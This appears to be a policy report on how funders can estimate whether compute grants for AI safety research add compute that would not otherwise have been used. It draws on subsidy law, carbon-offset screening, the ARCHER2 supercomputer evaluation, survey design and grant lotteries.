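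A small expense sometimes stops researchers from using free compute worth far more. In a 2022 online discussion about a shared cluster for safety researchers, one participant described a Google programme that lends out TPUs, the company's own AI chips. The chips were free, but users had to pay for the storage and ordinary servers needed to run them. The participant said that many people couldn't get the funding for this, which was less than $500 a month, and so couldn't use more than $50,000 a month of TPU time. This is one person's recollection, with no count of the people affected. If it is right, $500 in cash would have added far more compute than $500 in GPU credits, and a reviewer could have discovered this by asking what stopped the applicant from using the free chips.

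An applicant's recent projects are better evidence of a compute shortage than general complaints. CSET has published its questionnaire, so a funder can reuse the questions about projects that respondents rejected, revised or abandoned, and ask for an example of each. The funder can then check the answers against cluster records. A lab that used 40% of its quota last year was not short of GPU-hours in general, though it may have lacked the right kind. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents had clusters that could not spread a job over several machines. The funder can also compare the size of the request with the group's past experiments. Using 100,000 GPU-hours in six months takes about 23 GPUs running day and night, and a group whose largest experiment used four may need an engineer before it can use that many.

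### Tests in subsidy law

The European Union and the United Kingdom both include additionality in their public subsidy rules. Under the EU's General Block Exemption Regulation, governments can give many kinds of aid without prior approval from the European Commission. The aid must usually have an "incentive effect", which generally means that the recipient applied in writing before starting work. A binding order for equipment counts as starting, but a feasibility study does not. According to CMS, a law firm, the exemption covers fundamental research projects up to €40 million per recipient, far above the £1 million maximum for a grant from AISI's fund.

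The European Commission planned to adopt a revised regulation by the end of 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER* reports that the draft simplifies the rules on the incentive effect and the start of work.

The EU rule is easy to check and excludes the most obvious cases, in which a lab has already paid for the GPUs. But a lab that already has the money can pass by applying a week before it starts. Applicants can also present finished work as a plan, a strategy that *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* describes as effective and popular. A compute programme would also have to adapt the rule, because applicants need trial runs to estimate how many GPU-hours to request. It could allow trial runs and refuse to fund only runs that the lab has already begun or booked.

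The UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 sets a more demanding principle, that a subsidy should not normally cover costs the recipient would have funded without it. For the researcher with $10,000 of credits, a public funder could pay for the $4,000 of extra compute but not for the $6,000 she would have spent anyway. Officials applying this principle must estimate what the recipient would have spent without the subsidy, which the EU's test of dates does not require.

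Neither law would apply to most academic compute awards. Both concern public support for organisations that offer goods or services on a market, and a university doing independent research for publication does not normally count as one. If a university also rents out its machines, the Commission can disregard the commercial use up to 20% of annual capacity, according to CMS. On a cluster of 256 GPUs, that is about 450,000 GPU-hours a year. The laws also would not cover support from CAIS, Anthropic and OpenAI, which is private, or from NAIRR, which is American. The UK Act is more likely to apply to a British start-up that receives compute paid for by AISI. Other funders can still adopt either test voluntarily.

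### Carbon offsets and the Indian wind farms

Carbon-offset programmes judge additionality one project at a time, because a company that buys an offset may emit more itself. If it does, and the project behind the offset would have gone ahead anyway, total emissions rise. The largest such programme, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), issued offsets to projects in developing countries. Its tests are among the most elaborate attempts to screen applicants for additionality.

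In the investment test, assessors calculate a project's rate of return with and without the income from selling offsets. The project passes if the return exceeds a benchmark with that income but not without it. In the barrier test, the developer identifies an obstacle, such as a lack of finance or unfamiliar technology, that would stop the project without the offsets.

In an investment test for compute, a lab might have $40,000 for GPUs and say that the smallest version of its study worth running costs $60,000. A $50,000 credit would cover the shortfall, so the lab passes. If a $35,000 version would answer the same question, the lab could have run it without the credit and should fail. The result depends on the cost of the smallest worthwhile study, which the applicant understands better than the reviewer. A barrier test is simpler but easier to pass. Any of the 85% of academics who have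 no cloud budget could name that as a barrier, even if their university cluster would have been sufficient.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the Clean Development Mechanism's screening worked for wind power in India. The researchers collected data on 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had registered for offsets. For each registered farm, they looked for an unsubsidised one built in the same state and year that was no larger, on a site no windier, and no closer to a grid connection. If this less favourable project was profitable enough to build without offsets, the registered one should have been too.

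In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, with CDM support. Ten miles away, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without it, on a less windy site three miles farther from a substation. The team found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 registered farms, which accounted for 52% of the offsets approved for Indian wind projects. These figures are minimums, because some farms that would have been built without support may have had no less favourable unsupported farm to compare them with.

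The method assumes that farms in the same state and year did not differ in some other way that made the subsidised ones less profitable. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, and the result held. They calculate that a lottery would have given fewer offsets to these farms than the CDM did. They attribute this to the Indian authorities favouring projects that contributed most to development, which were often larger and in better locations, and to the CDM board's limited means to vet the projects it received.

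Reviewers of research proposals could easily select projects that would have gone ahead without the subsidy, because they favour teams with good track records and experienced staff, and those teams tend to have other money. A carbon offset that funds such a project fails at its only purpose, but a research funder can also properly aim for scientific quality. A programme can therefore reasonably fund a strong team even when the award adds less compute than it would elsewhere. It should score merit and need separately, so that evaluators can later see how much additional compute it gave up for quality.

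Evaluators could also borrow the method used for wind farms. If one lab ran an experiment without a subsidy, a subsidised lab with a larger budget, more GPUs and similar staff could probably have done so too. But experiments are harder to match than wind farms, and a lab that can afford an experiment may prefer to spend the money on a different one. A lab without a subsidy also often runs a smaller study, whereas a wind farm is either built or not. The comparison would identify some doubtful awards but would not give an additionality rate.

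### What applicants say they would have done

An applicant who admits that she would go ahead without the award may not get it. Even an honest applicant can be wrong about what she would do, because she has not yet had to find other funding. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) relied heavily on project developers' own documents, and Calel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these often rested on subjective arguments or omitted the data behind the calculations.

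Documents that the lab produced for another purpose are more reliable than what it says in its application. A grant budget shows how much the lab had set aside for compute and whether it could move the money to salaries. Cloud bills show what it was paying before it heard of the programme. A quotation for GPUs, or an internal request for cluster time, shows that it was already planning the work. None of these documents shows directly what the lab would have done without the subsidy, but they limit what it can plausibly claim.

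A programme can also withhold applicants' answers about what they would do if refused compute until reviewers have made their decisions. Telling applicants this in advance reduces their incentive to exaggerate. The programme then can't use those answers to select applicants, but it gets a better measurement.

Evaluators can check applicants' forecasts of how much compute they would use without an award against what rejected applicants go on to use. Suppose rejected applicants expected, on average, to run 20% of the requested GPU-hours without an award, but a year later had run 35%. Recipients' forecasts were probably too low as well. Evaluators should not simply apply the same correction to recipients, because the two groups may have had different access to money.

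Co-payment requires labs to pay part of the bill instead of only stating their need. If a programme pays 80% of a $250,000 bill, the labs must pay the other $50,000, so they are less likely to ask for hours they can't use. But paying a fifth of the price doesn't show that a lab would have refused to pay all of it, and the labs best able to contribute often have the most spending of their own that a subsidy could replace. A fixed contribution would also exclude people who could not afford the $500 a month needed to use Google's free chips.

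A commitment to maintain spending deals with displacement more directly. The researcher who would have spent $6,000 on compute could agree to keep spending that amount, which would make her whole credit additional. The programme can check her bills at the end of the year. It would need to make exceptions for labs whose grants have ended, and to base the commitment on the previous two years of spending so that applicants gain less by cutting their spending just before they apply.

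### Overlapping awards

*The National Institutes of Health Has Controls to Mitigate the Risk* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) sets out the three kinds of overlap that the NIH distinguishes. Scientific overlap means two applications propose substantially the same research. Budgetary overlap means an applicant requests something another source already pays for. Commitment overlap means a person has promised more than 100% of her working time.

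Budgetary overlap is the most direct concern for compute. A study that needs 30,000 GPU-hours and receives 20,000 from each of two programmes has 10,000 more than it needs. The lab may leave the surplus idle, divert it or use it on another safety project. Reviewers can catch the surplus by adding up the awards and comparing the total with the study's needs.

Overlap between programmes also makes additionality harder to estimate. Suppose two programmes each offer the full 30,000 hours, and the lab would have run nothing without them. If either programme disappeared, the other would still support the study, so neither adds any hours given the other, although together they add 30,000. An evaluator has to state whether the counterfactual includes the other programme, and two programmes should not both claim full credit for the same study.

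Signed declarations do not reliably reveal overlapping funding. Lauer's *Case Study in Research Integrity* describes a researcher who sent nearly identical applications to the NIH and another federal agency. Both agencies funded the project, although the researcher and the institution had certified "no overlap". The NIH discovered the duplication with software that compares the text of applications, and recovered money.

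Harold Garner and colleagues at Virginia Tech used text matching to look for duplicate funding across US funders. *Scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding, study says* (Delaplane, 2013) reports that they compared 858,717 summaries of grants and contracts from four federal agencies and a cancer charity, then read the closest matches. For 2007 to 2011 they found 39 similar pairs worth more than $20 million. *One Project, Two Grants?* (Cossins) reports that in a longer search the software flagged 1,300 applications, of which 167 pairs proved very similar, and that the team put the overlapping funding at $70 million over a decade. Garner also suggested, speculatively, that duplication could reach 2.5% of research funding if the software had missed as many cases as it does in searches for plagiarism. Without the full grant files, the team could not confirm that the similar pairs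 were true duplicates.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found no duplicates among 116 NIH grants, but this is limited evidence that duplicates are rare. It chose 71 of the grants because they belonged to the three investigators with the most grants, and only 45 at random. Even if one grant in forty were a duplicate, a random sample of 45 would contain none about a third of the time. The auditors also looked only for duplicates within the NIH, whereas a safety researcher is more likely to hold awards from several funders.

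Compute programmes can already do some text matching. The NAIRR Pilot said it would publish the title and abstract of every project it supported, so another funder could compare them with its own applications. But a short abstract provides little text to match, and an applicant can now have a language model reword a proposal in seconds. Similar wording can also describe two separate stages of one study. Programmes would learn more by exchanging lists of recipients, with the GPU-hours awarded, the dates and the experiments supported. Applicants can consent to this on the form that contains the other baseline questions.

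## What usage figures, value-for-money studies and surveys can show

Compute programmes usually publish how many people they support and what those people produce with their awards. Estimating additionality also requires a figure for what recipients would have done without the awards, and no safety compute programme appears to have published one.

### Users, papers and citations

CAIS lists about 50 papers that its cluster supported, and links to a Google Scholar page where readers can look up citations. Some are well-known safety papers, including one on automatically bypassing GPT-4's safeguards and one on testing whether AI systems deceive people or seek power. Others are less related to AI safety, such as a paper on detecting Android malware, so the number of safety papers depends on how one defines the field. CAIS supports professors at universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge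 and ETH Zurich, some of whom probably had access to other machines. The list doesn't show which papers needed the cluster.

NAIRR's totals are larger. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, and that for many teams it enabled "research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible to conduct". That is a claim about the counterfactual, but NSF does not say how many teams it covers. If a team could have run no safety experiments without the award, every GPU-hour it spent on them is additional, but if the work would only have been difficult, the team might have run most of those hours on another machine.

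| Published figure | What it helps to establish | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours used | Unused hours | What the used hours replaced |
| Teams or users | Whom to survey | How much other compute they had |
| Papers | Whether approved work took place | Whether it would have taken place anyway |
| Citations | How much attention the work received | How much it would have received without the award |
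| "Difficult or impossible" | That some recipients lacked good alternatives | How many, and for how many GPU-hours |

In the earlier example of 100,000 GPU-hours, the programme would have reported the same 95,000 hours used and the same number of teams even if the labs would otherwise have obtained every GPU-hour for safety research from another source.

Two programmes can also report the same work. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the inner workings of large language models, uses NAIRR resources and a cluster at the University of Illinois. If both list the resulting papers, anyone who adds up the lists will count those papers twice.

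Usage figures are more informative when they are low. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, explain that unusually low use can reveal an operating fault or a machine that does not suit its users. They are more cautious about good satisfaction survey results, which show that users like a facility but not that it is worth its cost. A researcher will probably be pleased with free GPUs even if she could have paid for them.

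### Market value divided by cost

A common way to judge whether a computing facility is worth its cost is to ask what its services would have cost elsewhere. Craig Stewart, Winona Snapp-Childs and colleagues developed a measure of this kind in 2023 for XSEDE, a network that gave US academics time on supercomputers, along with training and support, from 2011 to 2022. They called it a proxy for return on investment (ROI), because a facility that sells nothing has no ordinary financial return:

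ROI proxy = market value of the services provided ÷ cost of providing them

One way to estimate a cluster's value for money is to multiply the hours used by the price of similar cloud machines, then divide by the cost of the cluster's hardware, maintenance, staff, power and space. A ratio above 1 means the services would have cost more on the open market. Snapp-Childs and colleagues report that XSEDE's services scored between 2 and 3 for the fiscal years 2017 to 2022, so NSF would have paid two to three times as much to buy them commercially.

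That is useful to a funder deciding whether to run a service or buy it, but it does not measure additionality. Suppose a programme runs its own cluster and supplies 100,000 GPU-hours for $125,000, when the market price is $2.50 an hour. The hours have a market value of $250,000, so the ROI proxy is 2 whatever the labs would have done without them:

| Without the programme | Additional GPU-hours | ROI proxy | Market value of additional hours per $1 spent |
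|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labs buy all 100,000 hours themselves | 0 | 2 | $0 |
| Labs behave as in the earlier example | 47,000 | 2 | $0.94 |
| Labs run no experiments | 100,000 | 2 | $2 |

If the labs would have bought every hour themselves, the programme adds no compute to safety research but still scores 2, because the proxy counts replaced purchases at their full market price. It would also count hours that recipients resold at full market price, whatever the resale price. The last column is the ROI proxy multiplied by the additionality rate. A programme that scores 2 therefore needs a rate of at least 50% for its additional hours to be worth what it spent, and one that scores 3 needs at least 33%.

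The programme that adds no compute still saved the labs $250,000, but the ROI proxy is the same whether or not they spend the savings on safety research.

The result also depends on which market price the evaluator chooses. Cloud companies sell some machines cheaply but reserve the right to interrupt the work. Snapp-Childs and colleagues prefer the much higher price of reserved machines, because most researchers expect a cluster to be available without interruption. That is reasonable for long training runs, but a safety researcher sending short batches of prompts to a model might manage with interruptible GPUs. If those cost $1.25 an hour, the proxy in the example would fall to 1.

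Snapp-Childs and colleagues give a reason to expect little displacement at national facilities. They say these facilities are meant for exceptional needs, and that the allocation process would stop universities from handing over routine work. This is plausible for simulations that few other machines can run, but less convincing for a programme that selects mainly on scientific merit, because reviewers cannot reject work that could be done elsewhere unless they know what other compute the applicant could use.

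A programme can produce even larger figures by reporting the value of everything it supported. Snapp-Childs and colleagues give the example of XSEDE, where $200 million of investment supported $4.5 billion of research grants. They call this "leverage" and warn against treating it as a return, because the research also depended on other facilities. In an earlier study, some of them calculated that XSEDE's benefits would cover its costs if it deserved at least 1% of the credit, and argued that it did. However, credit is different from additionality. Half the credit for a paper could reasonably go to a cluster that added nothing, because the lab had another cluster available.

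### The ARCHER2 evaluation

A recent British evaluation estimated what researchers would have done without a subsidised machine. ARCHER2 is a supercomputer in Edinburgh that academics use mainly for simulations, with materials science accounting for 42% of use. One of the research councils that fund it commissioned the consultancy London Economics to value its benefits from 2021 to November 2026. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) compares the machine with two counterfactuals: the councils would have provided no national supercomputer ("do nothing"), or they would have kept its predecessor, ARCHER, which had about a fifth of the capacity ("business as usual").

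| | ARCHER2 compared with nothing | ARCHER compared with nothing | ARCHER2 compared with ARCHER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits | £4,266m | £1,464m | £2,802m |
| Public cost, including research grants | £512m | £217m | £294m |
| Return per £1 | £8.3 | £6.7 | £9.5 |
| Return per £1 without research spillovers | £5.2 | £3.6 | £7.3 |

The headline return of £8.3 comes from the do-nothing comparison, which Herr considers unrealistic but still the best way to capture the machine's total benefits. When the consultants varied their assumptions in 10,000 simulations, 90% of the results fell between £4.6 and £24.1.

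Research spillovers account for 87% of the benefits. These are gains to the wider economy from academic research, such as higher productivity in firms that use the results. The consultants calculated them by applying an estimated 40% annual return on public research spending in general to the grants of ARCHER2's users, not by observing spillovers from ARCHER2's projects. They assumed that the gains start after six years and last for twenty. The total is £3.7 billion, or about £9 for each £1 of public grants in the cost figure. That is roughly twice the central multiplier of £4.6 that Herr gives for public research funding. The model also includes spillovers from charity and company grants, which do not add to the public cost, but these grants are too small to explain the difference.

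A more basic problem is that the grants would have existed without the supercomputer. Herr accepts in a footnote that funders would probably have spent the money on other research, which would also have led to publications. The consultants therefore leave most of the value of publications out of the return of £5.2 per pound. By the same reasoning, if the other research would have been equally valuable to the economy, both the grants and their spillovers drop out of the comparison. That leaves £517 million of benefits against the machine's own cost of £99.6 million, which gives the £5.2.

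More than a third of that £517 million, £189 million, is money researchers saved by not buying commercial cloud computing. By the consultants' definition, this saving is on work that would have taken place anyway. A funder might well value it, but it belongs under displaced purchases in an account of additionality.

### How much of the work needed ARCHER2?

Using a survey of ARCHER2's users, the consultants divided the research into three parts:

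| Without ARCHER2, the research would have | Central estimate | Range | Benefit counted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Not taken place | 65% | 40–90% | Publications and spillovers |
| Run on commercial cloud | 10% | 1–29% | Avoided cloud costs |
| Run on other publicly funded machines | 25% | 0–59% | None |

This is much closer to an additionality estimate than a count of users or papers is. The consultants counted no research benefit for work that could have moved to another public machine. Herr considers this cautious, because those machines probably could not have absorbed all of ARCHER2's users. Some of the 25% would then have been lost or would have displaced other researchers' work.

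The estimate of avoided cloud costs is less conservative. The consultants collected cloud prices averaging 6.5 pence per core-hour (one processor core running for an hour), more than 20 times ARCHER2's notional charge of 0.16 to 0.3 pence. They assumed that researchers would have bought as many hours at the higher price. A group with a fixed budget would have bought far fewer, so some of the work in the 10% was probably additional too.

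The £8.3 return hardly changes with the estimated share of research that depended on ARCHER2, because that share, put at 65%, determines both the spillovers counted as benefits and the grants counted as costs. Rescaling the published figures to 40% cuts total benefits to about £3.0 billion but leaves a return of £8.4. At 90%, benefits are about £5.6 billion and the return is £8.3. Even at zero, the return would be about £8.7, because avoided cloud bills and benefits such as training would be compared with the cost of the machine alone. A funder interested in additionality should therefore use the 65% estimate rather than the £8.3 return.

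The 65% figure should not be applied to safety research, because rented GPUs can replace a free award more easily than they can replace a supercomputer. A larger share of a safety award could go to compute that labs would otherwise have bought, at least for labs with money to spend.

### What the survey's respondents said

The 65% estimate is the median answer users gave when asked how much of their research they could not do without ARCHER2. The survey had 201 respondents, equivalent to about 3.5% of the 5,750 accounts that had run jobs on the machine. The consultants sent it through the heads of research consortia, with several reminders, and probably missed doctoral students who had since left for jobs elsewhere. Herr also points out that respondents' main reward was the chance to help make the case for future funding, which would appeal most to people who depended on the machine.

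The wording of the questions made a large difference. When respondents were asked to imagine that neither ARCHER2 nor its predecessor existed, 74% said the effect on their work would be catastrophic and 26% said it would be major. Three in four strongly agreed that they could not do their work at all. But when asked what proportion of their work they could do without ARCHER2, respondents gave an average of 40%. People can easily say that a machine matters by strongly agreeing with a statement, but they have to give some thought to alternatives to estimate a percentage. The consultants calculated additionality of 90% from the answers about having neither machine, and used that as their upper limit.

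Answers also depended on the scenario. When respondents imagined that the old ARCHER was still running, the share who strongly agreed that they could not work at all fell from three in four to one in four. A safety programme would face the same problem if it asked recipients about their work "without this award" but did not say whether they could still apply to NAIRR or use their university's cluster.

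For the part of their work that could run elsewhere, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use other publicly funded machines in Britain, and fewer than 15% said the same of commercial cloud. Between 16 and 119 people answered each question about alternatives. To estimate how much of this work could have moved to the cloud, the consultants counted everyone who was likely to use it or had no view either way, which came to 28%. Counting only those who were likely to use it gives 14%, and adding those who were "somewhat unlikely" gives 49%.

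These are shares of people, but the consultants applied them to research. This can mislead when a few users account for most of the compute. Suppose nine small labs use 1,000 GPU-hours each and say they couldn't have run any of them without the award. A tenth lab uses 91,000 hours and says it could have run 80% of them anyway. The average lab depended on the award for 92% of its hours, but only about 27% of all the hours depended on it. A survey should record each respondent's GPU-hours and weight the answers by them.

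Self-reports also differed sharply from official records. In the survey, 2% of respondents said their work on ARCHER2 had led to a new company, which would mean 77 companies across all academic users. The research councils' database contained 6. The survey implied 231 patents and other items of intellectual property, while the database contained 4. Several people may have reported the same company, while the database misses anything that grant holders fail to enter. The consultants settled on 9 companies and 17 items of intellectual property, which is much closer to the database figures than to the survey's. A programme can reduce this uncertainty by asking respondents to name the company, paper or dataset they have in mind.

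### Writing a counterfactual question

Recipients of an award can do much more than carry on or give up. Without it, they might have run the same project with their own money, run a smaller version, waited, moved the work elsewhere or dropped it. A question should offer all of these answers, allow more than one, and ask for the GPU-hours that go with them. For an award of 10,000 GPU-hours, all spent on the approved project, the answers might translate into additional hours as follows:

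| Without the award, the lab would have | Safety GPU-hours without the award | Additional hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run the same project with its own money | 10,000 | 0 |
| Run it elsewhere, on a free university cluster | 10,000 | 0 |
| Run a smaller version | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Run it a year later | 0 in the first year, 10,000 in the second | 10,000 over one year, 0 over two |
| Dropped it for another safety project | 3,000 | 7,000 |
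| Dropped it and run no other safety experiments | 0 | 10,000 |

"Not at all" is the easiest answer to misread, because a safety researcher who would have dropped the approved project might have spent the same months on another. About two in five of ARCHER2's survey respondents strongly agreed that they would do different work if there were no national machine. The GPU-hours that the other project would have used belong in the counterfactual. If the approved project used 10,000 GPU-hours and the other would have used 3,000, only 7,000 are additional, but an evaluator who asked only about the approved project would count all 10,000.

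An answer of "elsewhere" also needs a follow-up question about where. About two in five of ARCHER2's respondents strongly agreed that they would move abroad. If a safety researcher would otherwise have taken her project to an AI company, the award adds research at her university but perhaps none to the field.

The main survey question could be: "Suppose this programme had refused your application, but all your other funding and computing had stayed the same. How many GPU-hours would your lab have used for safety research during the award period? Which machines would it have used, and who would have paid?" This wording specifies the counterfactual and the period, and covers the whole lab. The questions about size, timing and other projects can follow. The budget questions should go to the lead investigator, since a doctoral student may know what she ran but not what the lab could have afforded.

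Verbal scales are a weaker substitute. For new software, companies and intellectual property, the consultants asked how much ARCHER2 had contributed, on a scale from "no contribution" to "impossible without access". They converted each answer to a percentage range, such as 50–75% for a "large contribution" and 75–100% for "impossible". Averaging the answers gave ARCHER2 62% of the credit for software and 52% for new companies. These percentages depend on the consultants' conversion as much as on the answers. Researchers can also mean different things by a "large contribution", such as half of their experiments or nearly all of them.

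### Checking the answers

Like applicants, recipients have reason to exaggerate how much they need an award, especially if they hope to renew it. An independent evaluator can help by collecting the answers and giving the funder only totals. Honest mistakes can overstate or understate that need, since a recipient may underestimate the compute she would have found without the award or forget how long she would have waited for the university cluster.

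Invoices and cluster records provide the most direct check on what labs say they would have used without a programme. In the example of 100,000 hours, the labs used 112,000 GPU-hours for safety research with the programme and would have used 65,000 without it. Suppose they told an evaluator that they would have used only 40,000. The estimated additional hours would rise from 47,000 to 72,000, and the additionality rate from 47% to 72%. If the records showed that the same labs had used 62,000 hours in the year before the award, the evaluator should ask why they expected to cut their use by a third. If they had no good reason, such as the end of a large grant, the evaluator could report a range of 50,000 to 72,000 additional hours, with the lower figure based on the assumption that earlier use would have continued.

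Bills from the award period can also help show whether the free hours replaced purchases. If a recipient says they replaced none, but her lab's cloud bill fell from $5,000 a month to $1,000 when they began, the award probably displaced some purchases. A steady bill is weaker evidence that the award displaced none, because the lab might otherwise have spent more.

Refused applicants can report what actually happened to their projects without the subsidy. If 60% of recipients say they would have dropped their projects, but only 30% of refused applicants dropped theirs, the recipients may well have overstated how much they needed the subsidy. The gap could also come from differences between the groups. Refused applicants who found other money may be more willing to reply than those who left the field, and reviewers may have turned down projects that were easier to run without help. The evaluator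 should therefore report how many people in each group replied, and compare recipients mainly with applicants who narrowly missed an award.

### Do more GPUs go with more citations?

Programmes that report papers and citations usually imply that compute helped to produce them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined the link between compute and citations in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing. They recorded the most powerful set of GPUs that each paper reported. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher, compared with papers on the same topic from the same year. On a second citation measure, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

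Adding GPU power to a model that already included topic, conference, year and team size explained only another 0.4% of the variation in papers' citation rank. The fifth of papers with the most GPU power had 84–90% of all the power reported in their year, but only 27–32% of the citations.

Hao and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between compute and papers' reception in their study of foundation models. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, though total computing power correlated more strongly. Papers rejected from ICLR, a major AI conference, had used less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups' compute use overlapped almost entirely.

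The correlations look much stronger at the level of whole universities. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (Smith, Gemmill and colleagues, 2025) compared computing capacity and staff salaries with research output at five large US universities over several years. Each additional 100 teraFLOPS of capacity (a teraFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second) was associated with about 20 more publications a year, and each additional $100,000 in salaries for computing staff with 137 more. Within individual universities, the two inputs explained between 70% and 97% of the variation in publications.

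Hiring one more support specialist is very unlikely to produce 137 papers. A growing university appoints more professors, wins more grants and buys more computers, so publications and computing rise together even if neither causes the other. Research success can also lead to more computing, as when a department uses new grant income to expand its cluster. Such trends probably explain much of the close fit within each university.

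Comparing individual papers avoids only some of these problems. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institutions' visibility, the association in a slightly smaller sample fell from 3.1 percentile points to 2.7. They do not present the result as causal, and warn that other differences between authors and projects may remain. For example, a lab with an unusually promising idea may attract both GPUs and citations.

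Their measure also leaves out a good deal of safety research. It records the size of the machine but not the hours used, and it misses computing that researchers buy through a company's model service. A study that sends thousands of prompts to a commercial model may report no GPUs, so the data might give no information about the value of a $1,000 model credit.

Even if compute were shown to increase citations, an evaluator would still need to know how much compute the award had added to calculate an additionality rate. In the example, the programme raised the compute used for the labs' safety research from 65,000 GPU-hours to 112,000, an increase of 72%. If Chen and colleagues' estimate were causal and applied to hours as well as hardware, this would raise a paper's citation rank by about 0.8 percentile points. If the labs would have obtained all the hours anyway, the effect would be zero,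 although their papers would still list many GPUs and might be highly cited. To estimate the added compute, the evaluator needs to compare recipients with similar researchers who did not get the award, but recipients tend to differ from other researchers in talent, money and ambition, which few programmes record.

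## Allocating compute by lottery

A programme with more suitable applicants than awards can choose the winners by lottery. Winners and losers will then differ in talent, money and ambition only by chance, and with enough applicants the two groups will be alike on average. What the losers do next is therefore good evidence of what the winners would have done without the award.

### How to run the draw

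A lottery need not replace expert review. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, describe a partial form in which reviewers first take out the applications that clearly deserve funding and those that clearly do not. Chance decides among the rest. A compute programme with 200 applications for 60 equal awards could take these steps:

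1. Collect baseline records and consent to follow-up from all 200 applicants, and tell them that chance will decide some awards.
2. Reject the 80 proposals that are unsound or outside the programme's remit.
3. Fund the 20 that reviewers agree are the best.
4. Draw 40 winners by lot from the other 100.
5. Follow all 100 for the same period, with the same questions and the same records.

The 20 direct awards are not part of the trial, because no comparable applicant went without an award. If the best applicants also have the most money, their awards probably displace more compute than awards in the trial do.

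Funders differ in which applications they enter into the draw. At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, reviewers filter out weaker proposals and award half the money to the strongest, and a draw allocates the other half, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, enters every application that meets its quality threshold. A compute programme that followed the British Academy would also learn how much its compute helps the strongest applicants, but it would have to turn some of them away.

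A lottery can give some applicants better odds than others. For example, a programme could make labs without their own GPUs twice as likely to win as labs that have them, as long as it records the odds and evaluators compare winners and losers within each group.

### Randomising the amount or the start date

A programme that can't refuse suitable applicants can randomise how much compute they get. Suppose it gives 50 labs 1,000 free GPU-hours each and another 50 labs 3,000 each. If the labs with larger awards use 1,200 more hours for safety research on average, the additionality rate of the extra 2,000 hours is 60%. This comparison doesn't measure the rate for the first 1,000 hours, which probably displace more of the compute labs would have bought anyway, since small awards work more like cash. But a funder needs the rate for the extra hours when choosing between many small awards and fewer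 large ones.

The other option is to give everyone the same award but start half of them six months later. This suits a cluster that can't serve everyone at once. The comparison ends when the second group starts, so it can't show long-term effects. It can also exaggerate additionality, because labs that know free compute is coming may put off buying any, and so use less while they wait than they would have without the programme.

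### The Dutch and Manchester vouchers

The closest precedents are lotteries for innovation vouchers, which small firms can spend only on outside help with new products or methods. In September 2004, 1,044 Dutch firms applied for 100 vouchers worth €7,500 each, to spend at universities and other public research institutes. A notary drew the winners. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) analysed telephone interviews with 71 winners and 242 losers. In the last three months of 2004, 87% of the winners commissioned research, compared with 8% of the losers. Of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for an additional project, one paid for a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused.

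The firms' own estimates came close to this result. Of the winners who used their vouchers, 76% said they would have commissioned fewer projects without one, and 86% of losers said they would have commissioned more with one. This is encouraging for surveys of compute recipients, although a firm deciding on one small project can judge what it would have done otherwise more easily than a lab with several grants and a university cluster can.

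Between January and April 2005, 19 lottery losers commissioned research, compared with only 3 winners. If none of these firms had already done so in 2004, the gap between winners and losers narrowed from 79 percentage points to 75. Losers could also apply for one of 400 new vouchers in March 2005, so some of their later projects may have been subsidised. A compute programme that lets losers reapply should record any hours they win, or it can no longer use them to estimate what happens without the programme.

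Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran a similar trial around Manchester in 2009 and 2010. It drew 150 winners from 672 eligible firms and gave each £4,000 to spend with a design, advertising or other creative business. Firms had to add at least £1,000 of their own. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) reports that 96% of winners went ahead with their projects, compared with 12% of the losers who answered the first survey.

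The later effects were smaller. The evaluators asked firms twice whether they had introduced anything new in the previous six months:

| Type of innovation and time since the project ended | Winners | Losers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New product or service, 6 months | 72.4% | 55.9% | 16.5 |
| New product or service, 12 months | 70.8% | 63.0% | 7.8 |
| New process, 6 months | 63.8% | 47.2% | 16.6 |
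| New process, 12 months | 47.7% | 51.0% | −3.3 |

Neither gap at twelve months was statistically significant. For processes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to 9 points, so the early effect had clearly faded. For products, it runs from about −4 to 19, which includes the original 16.5, so the trial was too small to show whether that effect had faded. Fifteen winners told interviewers that the credit had brought their project forward, so part of the early gap probably came from winners doing work sooner.

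Evidence on the long-term effects of the Dutch vouchers depends on the source of the data. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found that winners did not work with public institutes more often than losers over the following year and a half, but half of the 2004 winners did not respond to the interview. Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, instead used official statistics on the firms that applied in 2004 and 2005. Twelve years after the draw, winners had 12% more R&D hours and 12% more employment than losers. Official records don't depend on which firms respond to an interview, and the equivalent records for compute are cloud bills and cluster logs.

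The design of these trials applies to safety compute better than their results do. Only about one firm in ten bought the service without a voucher, whereas many safety labs already rent GPUs, so a compute lottery would probably show much more displacement.

### Measuring displacement

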